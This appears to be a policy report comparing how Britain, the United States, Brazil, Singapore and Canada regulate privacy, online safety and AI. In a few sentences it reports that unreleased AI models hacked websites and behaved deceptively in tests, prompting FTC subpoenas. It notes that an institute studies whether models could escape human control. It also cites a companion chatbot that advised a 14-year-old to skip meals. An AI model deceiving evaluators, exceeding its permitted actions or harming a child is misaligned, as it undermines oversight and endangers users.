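In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, a third of the AI uses that financial firms reported came from outside suppliers, and 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used. The Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party", which lets the financial regulators set rules for its services to the industry. The Treasury Committee complained in January that no AI or cloud company had yet been designated. Designation would help banks, but the rules would not cover the same supplier's services to a hospital.

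The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), which accompanied its September report, states that British law applies to AI mainly when it is used, so it regulates users more than designers, and that regulators have no power to test a system before release or to stop it. The committee wants a single statutory AI body that would take complaints, write codes of practice and punish violations. It would not necessarily absorb the sector regulators, so the FCA could keep its lending rules while the new body dealt with developers.

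The government's deadline to answer passed without any commitment, according to *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, a page by the campaign group Privacy International. In a Lords debate on 4 June, one speaker attributed the hesitation to fear of impeding growth (transcript in Parallel Parliament, 2026).

### Expertise without powers: the AI Security Institute

Britain has pooled its expertise on advanced AI models in a government institute separate from all of its regulators. The government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 from a taskforce with £100 million in funding, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its staff test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone hack a network or make a biological weapon, and study whether a model could escape human control. By the end of 2025 it had tested more than 30 advanced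 models. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that the institute was evaluating the latest generation in October, after working with developers and the US government.

Thirteen regulators could not each hire such a team, and the institute can recruit people who might not join a conventional regulator. Its early leaders included Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, formerly of OpenAI. A hospital regulator and a financial regulator could both use its test results without merging or changing their duties. So the need for scarce engineers is a weak argument for a combined regulator, at least in a country willing to pay for a shared institute.

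The institute can't make anyone cooperate. In 2024 the science committee found that some developers had not given the institute their models for testing before release, as Mark Rowe reported in *MPs on AI*. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* made the wider criticism that the institute "is not a regulator". Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute sees a model in time, hears about an incident, or can get the company to act when they disagree about safety. The MPs listed ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any power to demand access to a model or halt its deployment.

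Giving the institute those powers may make developers share less with it and put off researchers who prefer testing to enforcement. To avoid this, Parliament could give a regulator the power to demand a model, and the regulator would then ask the institute to test it. A compulsory request would probably still make developers more guarded, but a developer that refused would face consequences.

In October the government tabled a clause for its cyber security bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products (Smith, 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*). Smith objects to how much discretion the clause would leave to the government. That discretion also matters for independence, because a minister courting investment from an AI company would find it awkward to order an inspection of it.

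The institute is at risk of capture even without powers, because it depends on companies for access and so has some reason not to embarrass them. In 2024 a Lords committee warned of a "real and growing" risk that AI firms would capture policymaking (SCL, *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs*, 2024). The committee asked for better governance and transparency at the institute and its parent department (Burges Salmon, *Large language models and generative AI House of Lords report*).

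### The Federal Trade Commission as a generalist

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), founded in 1914 and responsible for both competition and consumer protection, is the nearest thing the United States has to a general digital regulator. Its main consumer protection power is to enforce a ban on "unfair or deceptive" practices in most of the economy. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The FTC has built most of its privacy enforcement on this ban and a law covering the data of children under 13. Since May 2026 it has also enforced a duty on platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent. It therefore covers parts of online safety, privacy and AI oversight, but none of them completely.

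The advantage of this breadth is clearest in the case of Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that used facial recognition to look for shoplifters. The software wrongly flagged customers, and staff followed or accused some of them. In December 2023 the FTC barred the company from using facial recognition this way for five years and made it delete the images and any algorithms developed from them. The same investigators dealt with the data, the software's errors and the treatment of shoppers.

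The agency treated companion chatbots in the same way. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they limited harm to children and how they used personal information from conversations. Britain would split these questions between Ofcom and the Information Commission. The orders were part of a study, not an enforcement action. Teenagers are already using these apps, and the FTC can take years to publish the results of such studies (Claims Journal, 2025).

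The FTC's investigation of AI developers is more forceful. On 14 October 2026 it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, after a series of incidents in which unreleased models had hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported that the agency wanted documents on the incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. A spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas the next day, and *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) dates the start of the inquiry to the summer. According to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026), on 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and its spokesperson said it had also demanded testimony from people at other AI companies,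 which it did not name.

No sector regulator could have asked for all of this, so the FTC's general law fills part of the gap. But the law fits the problem badly. A model that breaks into another company's website during a test may not have injured any consumer. The FTC could more easily argue that the developer had overstated its safeguards to customers. That gives developers a reason to promise less about safety, when a regulator would want them to promise more and keep those promises. A first violation also usually leads to an order rather than a civil penalty.

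The FTC's independence has weakened as well. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6-3 that the president may dismiss FTC commissioners without cause, overturning a 1935 precedent, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, co-chairs the president's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI. The agency's approach has closely followed the White House's. In December 2025 it cancelled an order against Rytr, an AI writing service, after the administration told it to review orders that might hold back AI. Ten months later it was subpoenaing the two best-known AI developers.

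Anthropic told investors that it expected to remain under disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi saw the testimony demands, which arrived on the day the company pitched its stock market listing, as apparent confirmation. But OpenAI received the same kind of subpoena, and the incidents were serious enough to justify questioning both companies. It is hard to tell a politically motivated investigation from a deserved one when the person who can dismiss the commissioners is also quarrelling with the company. Giving commissioners secure terms would at least remove that doubt.

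The states also enforce. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*, reported a joint state investigation of OpenAI in June. On the day of the FTC's subpoenas, a group of state attorneys general sued the company, alleging that it misled users, including children, about its chatbot's safety.

### Proposals for a new American regulator

Some Americans want a dedicated agency instead. Broadband Breakfast's *New Expert Agency May Be Necessary to Regulate Digital Economy, Say Panelists* (2026) quotes Blair Levin, a former chief of staff at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecoms and broadcasting, as saying at a conference that February, "Right now the government is dumb and stupid when it comes to AI." He thought this ignorance was partly deliberate.

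Senators Michael Bennet and Peter Welch have proposed a commission for digital platforms, and Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham have proposed another, but Congress has passed neither proposal. In 2025 the campaign group Public Knowledge renewed its call for a body covering competition, consumer protection and research across platforms and generative AI (Broadband Breakfast, *Public Knowledge Pushes for Digital Platform Regulator*, 2025). Mark MacCarthy would have one agency handle competition, privacy and the protection of free speech. In *Key functions of a digital regulatory agency* (2026), he suggests that Congress list the businesses the agency covers, such as search and social media, and provide for adding more as technology changes.

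On 25 February 2026 George Washington University's Institute for Data, Democracy and Politics and the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy centre, brought many of the people behind such plans together for a day. The organisers' own page, the Institute for Data, Democracy and Politics' *Designing a New Digital Regulator* (2026), counts more than 20 studies, books, articles and bills that propose or analyse a new agency. The meeting produced a list of unanswered questions instead of a blueprint, published as Lenhart and Ramzanali (2026), in *A Research Agenda to Inform Policy Design for a New Digital Regulator*. Several of them bear directly on whether to combine mandates:

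- Which industries should the agency cover, and how should it share work with the FTC, the FCC and the federal standards institute NIST?
- Which privacy and competition powers conflict with each other?
- Could licensing, trials or sandboxes support tests of a model before its release?
- Should Congress fund it each year, or should money come from industry fees, as at the FDA, or from the central bank, as at the federal consumer finance regulator?
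- How can the design prevent capture and protect the agency's work when the presidency changes hands?

The June ruling made the last question harder, because a commission gives less protection now that the president can dismiss its members. The Court did not, however, let the president dismiss a central bank governor, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*. Congress would probably struggle to persuade judges that a technology regulator deserves the same exception.

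Another idea leaves more to the industry. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) reported in July that AI companies and the administration might agree on a body to oversee the most advanced models, similar to FINRA, the private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. Brokers fund FINRA, and a federal agency oversees it. A similar body for AI could pay engineers well and start work quickly, but the companies it policed would fund it, and there are far fewer leading AI developers than stockbrokers.

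Any of these agencies would in effect be a sector regulator for technology companies. It would understand AI models better than the FDA does but lending less well than a financial regulator does, so it could not replace either. Public Knowledge's *Digital Regulator Proposal Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) accepts this and would let the FTC and state regulators keep their powers, because a new agency might fail to act or abuse its position. State attorneys general could then continue enforcing the law, but a chatbot company would have one more regulator to answer to.

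## Brazil and Singapore: regulators that already combine these mandates

Brazil and Singapore each give privacy and online safety to one agency, although several critics of Canada's proposed commission say that no comparable country does. Brazil's data protection authority, the Agência Nacional de Proteção de Dados (ANPD), has enforced a children's online safety law since March 2026. Singapore has combined the two mandates for longer in its media and telecoms regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which also runs the government's AI governance programmes. The critics would have a stronger case if they said that no country has a proven model, because Brazil's is nine months old and Singapore's regulator works under ministers.

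### How ANPD took on children's safety

Brazil's general privacy law, the LGPD, dates from 2018 and resembles the GDPR. ANPD started work in November 2020 inside the president's office, which supplied its budget and premises. Officials on loan from other parts of government filled its 36 posts. It became a separate legal body in 2022, and in January 2023 the government linked it to the Ministry of Justice, which took over its administrative support.

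On 17 September 2025 President Lula signed the children's law, ECA Digital, and issued a decree naming ANPD to enforce it. The same day, a provisional measure turned ANPD into a regulatory agency. Such measures take effect at once but lapse unless Congress approves them, and Congress confirmed this one in February 2026. The law firm Trench Rossi Watanabe (2025) explained that the new status gave ANPD the same kind of autonomy as other federal regulators, including over its finances.

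ECA Digital covers online services aimed at children or likely to be used by them. It has rules on age assurance, parental supervision, games and advertising. It also requires these services to ensure a high level of privacy, data protection and safety (Câmara dos Deputados, 2025). A Brazilian judge or official therefore has to consider privacy and safety together, whichever agency enforces the law.

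| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main laws ANPD enforced | LGPD | LGPD; ECA Digital from March |
| Staff | 157 public servants, up from 50 in 2021 | Up to 213 temporary staff due to join; 200 new permanent posts |
| Discretionary budget | R$14.0 million | R$15.6 million planned; R$39.0 million needed to expand, by ANPD's estimate |
| Directors' terms | Four years until September | Five years |

The budget figures in the table come from *Importância, planejamento, propostas e ações da Agência Nacional de Proteção de Dados*, a presentation to the lower house of Congress by ANPD's president, Ortunho Junior (2025). ANPD's planned 2026 budget was about US$3 million, the smallest of the 12 federal regulatory agencies and less than a thirteenth of the telecoms regulator's. It was lower than ANPD's budget in any year from 2022 to 2024, when ANPD had only one law to enforce. ANPD has since reported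 an increase for 2026, but not its size.

The staffing plans look better. In *Cronologia*, the lawyers Palhares and Villela (2026) put ANPD's potential workforce in 2026 at more than 400. But the temporary staff can stay for at most five years, and in May ANPD was still asking the government for permission to hold the recruitment exam for its 200 permanent posts (MLex, *Brazil data agency seeks to hold public service exam*, 2026). ANPD will therefore have to train many people in two fields of law and then replace them.

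### The Discord suspension

MLex's *Brazil's ANPD unlikely to enforce ECA Digital violations until 2027* (2026) reported that in May 2026 ANPD officials did not expect to enforce ECA Digital strictly until the following year. ANPD acted sooner after the death of a 13-year-old girl, who allegedly died by suicide during a live broadcast on Discord, a chat and video service. In early August it opened an investigation and gave Discord five working days to explain its safeguards.

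On 12 August, two days before that deadline, ANPD ordered Discord to suspend Go Live, its live video feature, and similar tools in Brazil. Three working days passed between the opening of the case and the order, according to O Popular, which reported that ANPD justified its speed by a "pattern of risks". The order was precautionary, not a final ruling. If ANPD confirms violations, it can fine Discord up to R$50 million for each one.

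Few people dispute that ANPD may investigate Discord, but Moraes (2026), in *ANPD tem poder para fiscalizar Discord, mas competências ainda são discutíveis*, reported specialists' view that its suspension of a Discord feature was open to challenge. Under ECA Digital, only the courts may suspend a company's activities as a penalty, so the question is whether ANPD may suspend one feature as a precaution. Discord appealed, and ANPD was still reviewing the appeal in late August. In December, Haikal and Becker (2026), in *O caso Discord e o teatro de segurança da ANPD*, still questioned the agency's powers, the measure's proportionality and its effect on competition.

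Several civil society organisations defended the order as balanced and grounded in the law, in a statement published by the children's rights group Alana (2026). The strongest argument for their position is that wrongly suspending live video would inconvenience users for some weeks, while wrongly delaying a suspension could lead to a death. This justifies acting before the investigation ends, but it is a weaker reason for acting two days before the company's answer was due, unless ANPD had evidence that those two days mattered.

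The case also involved a conflict between privacy and safety. On 2 March, shortly before ECA Digital took effect, Discord had switched on end-to-end encryption for voice and video calls worldwide. Only the people in an encrypted call can see or hear it, so the company can't scan the video for signs of harm. ANPD said the change made live video harder to monitor (Rodrigues, 2026, *Criptografia do Discord dificulta monitoramento de lives, aponta ANPD*).

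A privacy authority is normally the public body most likely to defend encryption. In Australia, the privacy regulator wrote to eSafety when it thought a plan for age checks went too far. In Brazil, one agency was responsible for both privacy and online safety, and it used its safety powers. It may have weighed the privacy of ordinary users carefully, but there was no separate privacy regulator to object if it didn't.

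### Have the two mandates produced joint decisions?

ANPD's other large case of the summer was about privacy. On 25 August it fined the Brazilian arm of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, R$153.7 million (US$29.7 million) after finding that TikTok had processed teenagers' data without a valid legal basis and had breached the LGPD's principles of security and accountability. *Understanding Brazil’s $29.7 Million TikTok Fine Over Children’s Data* (Dias, 2026) called it the first fine on a major technology company in Brazil for misusing personal data.

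ANPD also ordered the company to delete the data of users aged 13 to 18 who do not have a legal representative named within 60 working days, according to Diário da Região's *Brasil multa TikTok em R$ 153,7 mi por falhas em dados* (2026). This privacy penalty is also partly a child safety measure, since teenagers can stay only if an adult is linked to their account. TikTok will therefore have to collect information about parents.

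Separate online safety and privacy regulators could have made these two decisions, because ANPD acted on Discord under ECA Digital and on TikTok under the LGPD. The TikTok proceeding began in 2021, four years before ANPD had any online safety mandate. There is no clear example yet of a Brazilian decision that needed both laws.

The closest candidate is a rule on fake intimate images. In May 2026, after a Supreme Court ruling on platforms' liability, two presidential decrees updated the rules under Brazil's 2014 internet law, the Marco Civil. They gave platforms new duties towards all users, including a duty of care, and required measures to stop AI tools generating sexual images of people without their consent. ANPD shares responsibility for enforcing the decrees. In a planning note for 2027 and 2028, ANPD (2026) noted that making such an image usually requires a person's photographs, voice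 or other personal data, so the LGPD applies as well. One set of guidance could cover both the data a developer may use and what its filters must block. ANPD was also among the authorities that responded to Grok. It has proposed writing rules on fake intimate images but has not yet done so.

Companies may see a smaller benefit sooner. ANPD is adapting its existing inspection and fining procedures to cover ECA Digital, according to the law firm BMA, so a company accused of breaking both that law and Brazil's data protection law would face one procedure.

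### Privacy work slowed, but it was slowing already

ANPD's annual report, *Relatório Anual Circunstanciado 2025* (2026), shows a poor year for privacy enforcement. ANPD concluded no penalty cases, compared with three in 2023 and six in 2024. It published neither of the two regulatory projects it had planned, whereas three major privacy regulations had come out the year before. It beat its targets for more visible work, holding nine events against a target of two and carrying out 106 activities with partner organisations against a target of 24.

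The multitask model predicts this pattern, but the new mandate can't have caused most of it, because ECA Digital became law only in September. Penalty cases were already taking longer before then, averaging 609 days in 2024, up from 474 in 2023. ANPD blames a lack of permanent staff for many of its problems, and 27.6% of its staff left during 2025.

In the one documented case of displacement, ANPD had planned to propose safeguards for children's data in 2025, such as ways of checking users' ages, but postponed the work to 2026 and 2027 because of ECA Digital. Merging two overlapping projects is sensible, so the delay is weak evidence of neglect.

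ANPD's planning note gives a more worrying picture of 2026. Of the 19 projects on its agenda for 2025 and 2026, ANPD had finished one by the second half of this year, 17 were under way, and one had not started. Three of the 19 concern ECA Digital, and ten are left over from the previous two-year agenda. ANPD's inspectors still want more privacy rules, and most of the 15 subjects they suggested for the next agenda are about privacy, including biometric data and AI that infers people's emotions.

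The TikTok fine shows that large privacy cases can still reach a decision. It is too early to tell whether new ones will start at the same rate, particularly as ANPD's president has said the agency may extend inspections to 37 higher-risk platforms under ECA Digital (Neri, 2026, *Efeito Discord*).

### How far ANPD is from ministers

ANPD's board has five seats. The president of Brazil chooses the directors, the legislature must approve them, and they serve fixed terms. On paper, these rules protect individual decisions from ministers about as well as CNIL's structure does. The annual report lists only four sitting directors after one term ended in November 2025.

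ANPD's practical independence is less certain. MLex's *Brazil’s privacy regulator probes Discord over child safety measures after girl’s death* (2026) reported that the Discord investigation began after a recommendation from the government's Digital Rights Secretariat. The secretariat belongs to the Ministry of Justice, to which ANPD is linked, and Discord sent that ministry a 20-page account of the case. A government office should pass on a report this serious. But ANPD acted before its own deadline, less than two months before a general election, and Alana's statement acknowledged the public argument over the episode's political meaning. None of this shows that a minister influenced the decision, but a regulator with its own buildings, staff and money could more easily dismiss such suspicions.

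ANPD depends on borrowed staff and ministry support, an arrangement fairly close to the one in Austria that the EU's Court of Justice rejected. Unlike Austria's authority, though, ANPD is legally separate from the ministry.

Another weakness is the reliance on decrees. President Lula used them to make ANPD the enforcer of ECA Digital and to give platforms their new duties under the Marco Civil. A later president could change either decree without asking Congress, and so could reduce the powers of an agency he or she disliked without sacking anyone.

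In March, months before the girl's death, a Senate committee considered a request by Seif and Alves for information on how ANPD was monitoring Discord (*Requerimento da Comissão de Direitos Humanos e Legislação Participativa n° 27*, 2026). ANPD later faced criticism for being slow, and in October it opened a page for complaints about social networks and apps (Correio do Povo, *Após críticas, ANPD cria página para receber denúncias contra redes sociais*). The senators' request evidently did not prompt early action, but it created a public record that the agency knew of the concern.

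### What the AI bill would add

ANPD already oversees some AI under privacy law. In July 2024 it ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' posts to train generative AI. It lifted the order at the end of August, after Meta agreed to tell users about the training and make it easier to object. It has also chosen three start-ups for an AI sandbox, which it runs with the United Nations Development Programme and the University of São Paulo.

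Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338/2023, would go much further. The Senate approved it in December 2024 and sent it to the lower house. The Senate's text would create a national system for AI regulation with ANPD as coordinator. Sector regulators would keep their powers, so the central bank would still supervise a bank's lending model. ANPD would write general rules, comment on the sector regulators' rules and represent Brazil abroad. It would also have full power to regulate and punish where an activity has no sector regulator.

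With that last power, ANPD would regulate companion chatbots, which fall into a gap in oversight in Britain. It would also oversee their stored conversations under the LGPD and their treatment of teenagers under ECA Digital. Brazil would then have a single regulator with all three mandates for this one product, though a bank's chatbot would still have two regulators.

Despite the term "central regulator", the Brazilian design resembles France's plan because existing authorities would do most of the oversight in both countries. France wants a ministry directorate to coordinate them, while the Brazilian Senate chose the privacy authority, ANPD. ANPD would coordinate agencies with several times its budget. They could ignore its advice more easily than its general rules, so its influence would depend heavily on whether the final law makes those rules binding on them.

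ANPD told the lower house in December 2025 that it was preparing for the role. Its planning note from the second half of 2026 still refers to the AI law as a future one, and deputies can change the Senate's design before they vote.

### Singapore's IMDA

IMDA came from a 2016 merger of Singapore's telecoms and media regulators. The country's privacy law, the Personal Data Protection Act, designates IMDA as the Personal Data Protection Commission, so the two are legally the same body. Unlike ANPD, IMDA also has a duty to develop the industries it regulates, and it offers them grants and training.

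| Subject | Who deals with it | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data held by companies | IMDA, as the privacy commission | Binding law, with fines |
| Large social media services and app stores | IMDA | Binding codes |
| AI models and systems in general | IMDA | Voluntary frameworks and tests |
| Individual victims of online abuse | Commissioner of Online Safety | Binding orders |

In February 2023, IMDA gained the power to order platforms to block the most harmful online content for users in Singapore. A code for six services, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube, followed in July 2023. It requires them to limit harmful content, protect children, let users report problems and send IMDA a report every year. A second code, for app stores, took effect in March 2025 and requires them to check users' ages.

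The AI work began in the privacy commission, which in 2019 published a framework for companies that use AI, covering topics such as human involvement in decisions and how to explain those decisions to customers. IMDA later launched AI Verify, a toolkit that companies use to test their own systems for qualities such as fairness and robustness. In 2024 it launched Project Moonshot, which does the same for large language models. No law requires companies to take part, and they decide whether to publish the results. IMDA can't stop the release of a model that does badly.

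This is a weaker form of AI oversight than the European Commission's, but it has built expertise. IMDA's engineers have spent years working out how to test AI products, which neither CNIL nor ANPD has done. IMDA's privacy staff have also made use of their closeness to these engineers. In March 2024 Singapore's privacy commission explained when companies may use personal data without consent to develop or improve AI systems. But CNIL issued similar guidance without a merger, so the combination may have helped but was not necessary.

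Age checks in app stores are where IMDA is most likely to make a joint decision on safety and privacy, since it both requires the checks and enforces the limits on the data they collect. Outsiders would not see how its staff settled any disagreement, though.

It is just as hard to tell whether privacy work slowed after the merger. The commission had enforced the privacy law's main rules for only about two years before it joined IMDA in 2016, too short a period for comparison. The commission has shown it can act against well-connected bodies. After hackers stole the records of 1.5 million patients in 2018, it fined a public healthcare group and its IT provider a total of S$1 million.

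Singapore's voluntary AI rules, which companies prefer, fit what Carrigan's research predicts about agencies that also promote an industry. But ministers and Parliament decided not to pass a general AI law, so a separate AI regulator with no duty to promote an industry would have had nothing more to enforce.

The clearest difference from Canada or the EU is that Singapore's regulator is less independent. IMDA is a statutory board under the Ministry of Digital Development and Information, whose minister appoints its members and can give it directions on policy. The privacy law does not apply to government agencies, so the privacy commission can't investigate a ministry's use of personal data. The EU's court would not accept this arrangement for a data protection authority. Parliament is also a weaker check than in most democracies, because one party has governed since 1959.

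### Why Singapore created a separate Online Safety Commission

Singapore's decision to create another body suggests that combining mandates did not solve most problems. IMDA reported in February 2025 that social media companies had failed to act promptly on more than half of legitimate complaints about harmful posts, including child abuse, cyberbullying and harassment, according to Connected to India's *Singapore moves to tighten online safety laws, plans powerful new regulator*. IMDA's codes could push a company to improve its complaints system over the following year, but they do little for someone who needs a post exposing their home address removed immediately.

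Parliament therefore passed the Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act on 5 November 2025, which created a Commissioner of Online Safety and an office, the Online Safety Commission. The commission opened on 29 June 2026 and takes reports directly from victims. The commissioner can order a platform to remove material or restrict an account. In these respects, the commission resembles eSafety more than Ofcom.

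The Act lists 13 kinds of harm. MLex's *Singapore launches Online Safety Commission under new online-harms law* (2026) names the five that the commission handles first: harassment, stalking, doxxing (publishing someone's identifying details to harm them), intimate image abuse and image-based child abuse. The commission is due to take on the others later, including abusive deepfakes and the disclosure of private information without consent.

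Doxxing and the disclosure of private information are privacy harms in the ordinary sense, but the privacy commission can do little about them because Singapore's data protection law covers organisations, not people acting in a personal capacity. So although Singapore has privacy and online safety in one regulator, a person whose ex-partner publishes their address goes to a different one. IMDA checks how companies run their systems, while the commissioner at the other regulator gives individuals quick help. This keeps a large caseload of urgent complaints away from the IMDA staff who test AI systems, which is the remedy Holmström and Milgrom's model suggests.

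The drawback is a new boundary between the commissioner and IMDA. If the same chatbot keeps producing intimate images of real people, the commissioner may notice the pattern first, through individual victims' cases, but only IMDA has the engineers to examine the cause. Five months is too short to know how well the two offices share what they learn.

The commissioner is also close to ministers. Two ministries announced the launch, and the first commissioner-designate is Francis Ng, a veteran civil servant, according to Mothership (2026). The Act gives victims one route that avoids the government, through new grounds for suing people who post harmful material, people who run online groups, and platforms. The first of these provisions took effect on the day the commission opened. A victim who can afford a lawyer can go to court even if the commissioner declines to act.

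## Canada's proposed Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission

Canada plans to move privacy enforcement from an established regulator to a body that does not exist yet, whereas Brazil gave a children's safety law to its existing privacy authority. The Canadian government introduced the two bills for this five days apart in June 2026. Bill C-34, the *Safe Social Media Act* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026), would create a Digital Safety Commission to regulate social media and AI chatbots. *Bill C-36* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026) would replace the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), the main privacy law for businesses, and turn the Digital Safety Commission into the Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission (Department of Justice Canada).

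The Privacy Commissioner of Canada, who now enforces PIPEDA, would oversee only how the federal government handles personal data. Journalists soon nicknamed the new body a “super-regulator”, as in BetaKit's *With update to Canada’s privacy laws, feds are building a “super-regulator”*.

The merger depends on C-36, which is well behind C-34 in Parliament. If only C-34 passes, Canada will have separate online safety and privacy regulators, roughly as Australia does.

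### Who would run it

C-34 provides for three to five full-time members, while the law firm Gowling WLG puts the number at five in its account of C-36. The cabinet would appoint members for renewable terms of up to five years. It would choose one as chair and, under C-36, another as Privacy and Consumer Data Commissioner. It could remove members only for cause, so a minister could not lawfully dismiss one over an unwelcome decision, a protection that American FTC commissioners no longer have.

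The privacy commissioner would work with at least one other member in a privacy division, which would approve industry codes of practice and try to settle complaints by mediation. The chair would supervise the commission's staff and allocate its work, so the privacy commissioner would have legal powers but no separate employees. The commissioner would also need the chair's consent to delegate powers to the division or other members.

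Until a chair and two other members are in office, C-34 lets the chair alone exercise all the commission's powers. Canada could therefore start with a one-person regulator like Australia's, but without the Australian regulator's ten years of experience.

The present Privacy Commissioner is an Agent of Parliament, one of a small group of officials, including the Auditor General, who answer to Parliament and not to the government. The contrast with the new post is large:

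| | Privacy Commissioner today | Privacy and Consumer Data Commissioner under C-36 |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Cabinet, after consulting party leaders and with the approval of both Houses | Cabinet alone |
| Term | Seven years | Up to five years |
| Removal | Only if both Houses ask for it | Cabinet, for cause |
| Reporting | Directly to Parliament | Through the commission's annual report, which a minister must present to Parliament |
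| Power over companies | Investigates and recommends; must go to court for a binding order | Proposes orders and penalties, which take effect unless someone asks for a review |
| Federal departments | Covered | Not covered |

### From a complaint to a penalty

Suppose a companion chatbot company with worldwide revenue of C$2 billion ignores teenagers' requests to delete their conversations, and a parent complains. The privacy commissioner must investigate unless a listed exception applies, for example if the complaint is trivial or the company has already given a fair answer. If the commissioner finds reasonable grounds to believe the company broke the law, and nobody has settled the complaint, the company receives a notice setting out the facts, a proposed order and possibly a penalty.

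The company then has 30 days to ask the commission to review the notice. The parent can also ask for a review, perhaps because the penalty looks too small. Complainants in many countries lack this useful right. If the commissioner closes the case without issuing a notice, the parent gets written reasons but cannot ask for this review.

The privacy commissioner cannot hear the review, but other members of the privacy division can. On a commission of three, only two members could hear it, and at least one of them would work alongside the commissioner in the division. The commission could also let a single member decide. After that, the case can go to the Federal Court. CNIL separates these roles more firmly by having a separate sanctions committee. C-36 drops an earlier bill's proposal for a separate tribunal, according to Gowling WLG's *Ottawa tables long awaited federal privacy reform legislation*.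 A tribunal would have made cases slower but given companies and complainants a decision-maker from outside the agency.

C-36 caps the penalty for all violations found in one investigation at C$10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. A company with C$2 billion in worldwide revenue could therefore pay at most C$60 million. C-34 uses the same figures but applies them to each violation, and it counts every day of a continuing violation separately. Ten days of failing to protect teenagers from harmful content could in theory cost the same company C$600 million. The commission is unlikely to impose a penalty near that amount, because both bills state that penalties are meant to promote compliance, not to punish. Still, where the same conduct breaks both laws, investigators would have much more leverage under the safety law, and privacy could become the secondary charge.

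A company that disobeys an order under C-34 can be prosecuted and fined up to C$20 million or 5% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026) puts the maximum penalty under C-36 at C$25 million or 5%.

### Growth and trade as factors in a privacy case

C-36 requires the commission, its privacy commissioner and its privacy division to weigh certain factors, where relevant, whenever they use their powers. These include the purpose of the law, the sensitivity of the data, the best interests of children, Canada's international trade obligations and the importance of "economic growth, competition and innovation". None of these automatically outranks privacy, but they apply to individual complaints as well as general policy. A large American company could argue that an order to stop using Canadians'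 data would hold back innovation or breach a trade agreement, and the commissioner would have to consider the argument.

C-34, by contrast, requires the commission to consider freedom of expression, equality, privacy and the perspectives of Indigenous peoples when it writes online safety rules. Its list does not include growth or trade. The same members would therefore have to consider innovation when deciding a privacy complaint but not when writing rules for chatbots. This difference seems hard to justify, since the companies are often the same, and it leaves the privacy mandate more exposed to commercial arguments than the online safety mandate.

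The commission's annual report must cover how it used its powers in relation to these factors, so MPs could ask how often trade or growth affected a decision. A published explanation in each case would be better, because in an annual report the commission could say only that it considered every factor.

### Age checks and the missing consultation

On its own, C-34 handles the conflict between safety and privacy quite well. An age check counts as adequate only if it works and the company protects the data, uses it for nothing else, and destroys it afterwards. Before issuing guidelines on age checks, the commission must consult the Privacy Commissioner and consider any recommendations. If it rejects one, it must tell the Privacy Commissioner why.

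C-36 would drop this duty. There is a sensible reason for this, since the commission would by then enforce privacy law itself, and consulting an official who deals only with government departments might seem pointless. But the new privacy commissioner may not be able to fill the gap. C-36 lets the other members of the privacy division keep using their powers under other laws, but does not give the commissioner the same permission. This implies that the commissioner would do only privacy work, and so might have no vote on age-check rules under the online safety law. The rest of the commission could then decide those rules without anyone whose main job is privacy.

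Besides age checks, the duty to consult in C-34 covers guidelines the commission must write on when a service should tell the Royal Canadian Mounted Police that a user may be about to kill or seriously injure someone. For a chatbot, that could mean handing over a private conversation. C-34 requires the commission to consult both the police and the Privacy Commissioner on these guidelines. If C-36 removes only the requirement to consult the Privacy Commissioner, the commission will still have to consult the police but no outside privacy body.

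Parliament could keep the benefit of the merger and avoid this loss by requiring the new privacy commissioner to give written advice on such rules and the commission to publish that advice with its reply. Otherwise, outsiders would have no equivalent of the letters between Australia's two regulators.

### What counts as AI oversight

C-34 regulates chatbots directly, which Britain does not yet do. It defines a chatbot service as a publicly available AI system that holds human-like conversations and could be used to simulate a lasting relationship, such as friendship, romance or therapy. A general assistant such as ChatGPT probably fits, since people can use it that way even if its maker has other uses in mind. Operators would have several duties:

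- They must reduce the risk that the chatbot produces harmful content, which includes encouraging a child towards disordered eating.
- If a user mentions suicide, self-harm or an intention to kill or seriously hurt someone, the chatbot must immediately break off and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people.
- They must reduce the risk that the chatbot poses as a human or a licensed professional, or uses manipulation to build an attachment that cuts the user off from other people.
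- They must give the commission a digital safety plan, publish it, and include a summary of any research they have done on these harms.

The operator of the companion chatbot that advised a 14-year-old to skip meals would breach the first duty if it lacked adequate safeguards. But the law applies only to services with more users than a threshold the cabinet will set, and to smaller ones the cabinet names because they pose a significant risk. A new companion app could therefore harm its users for some time before its operator had to file a plan.

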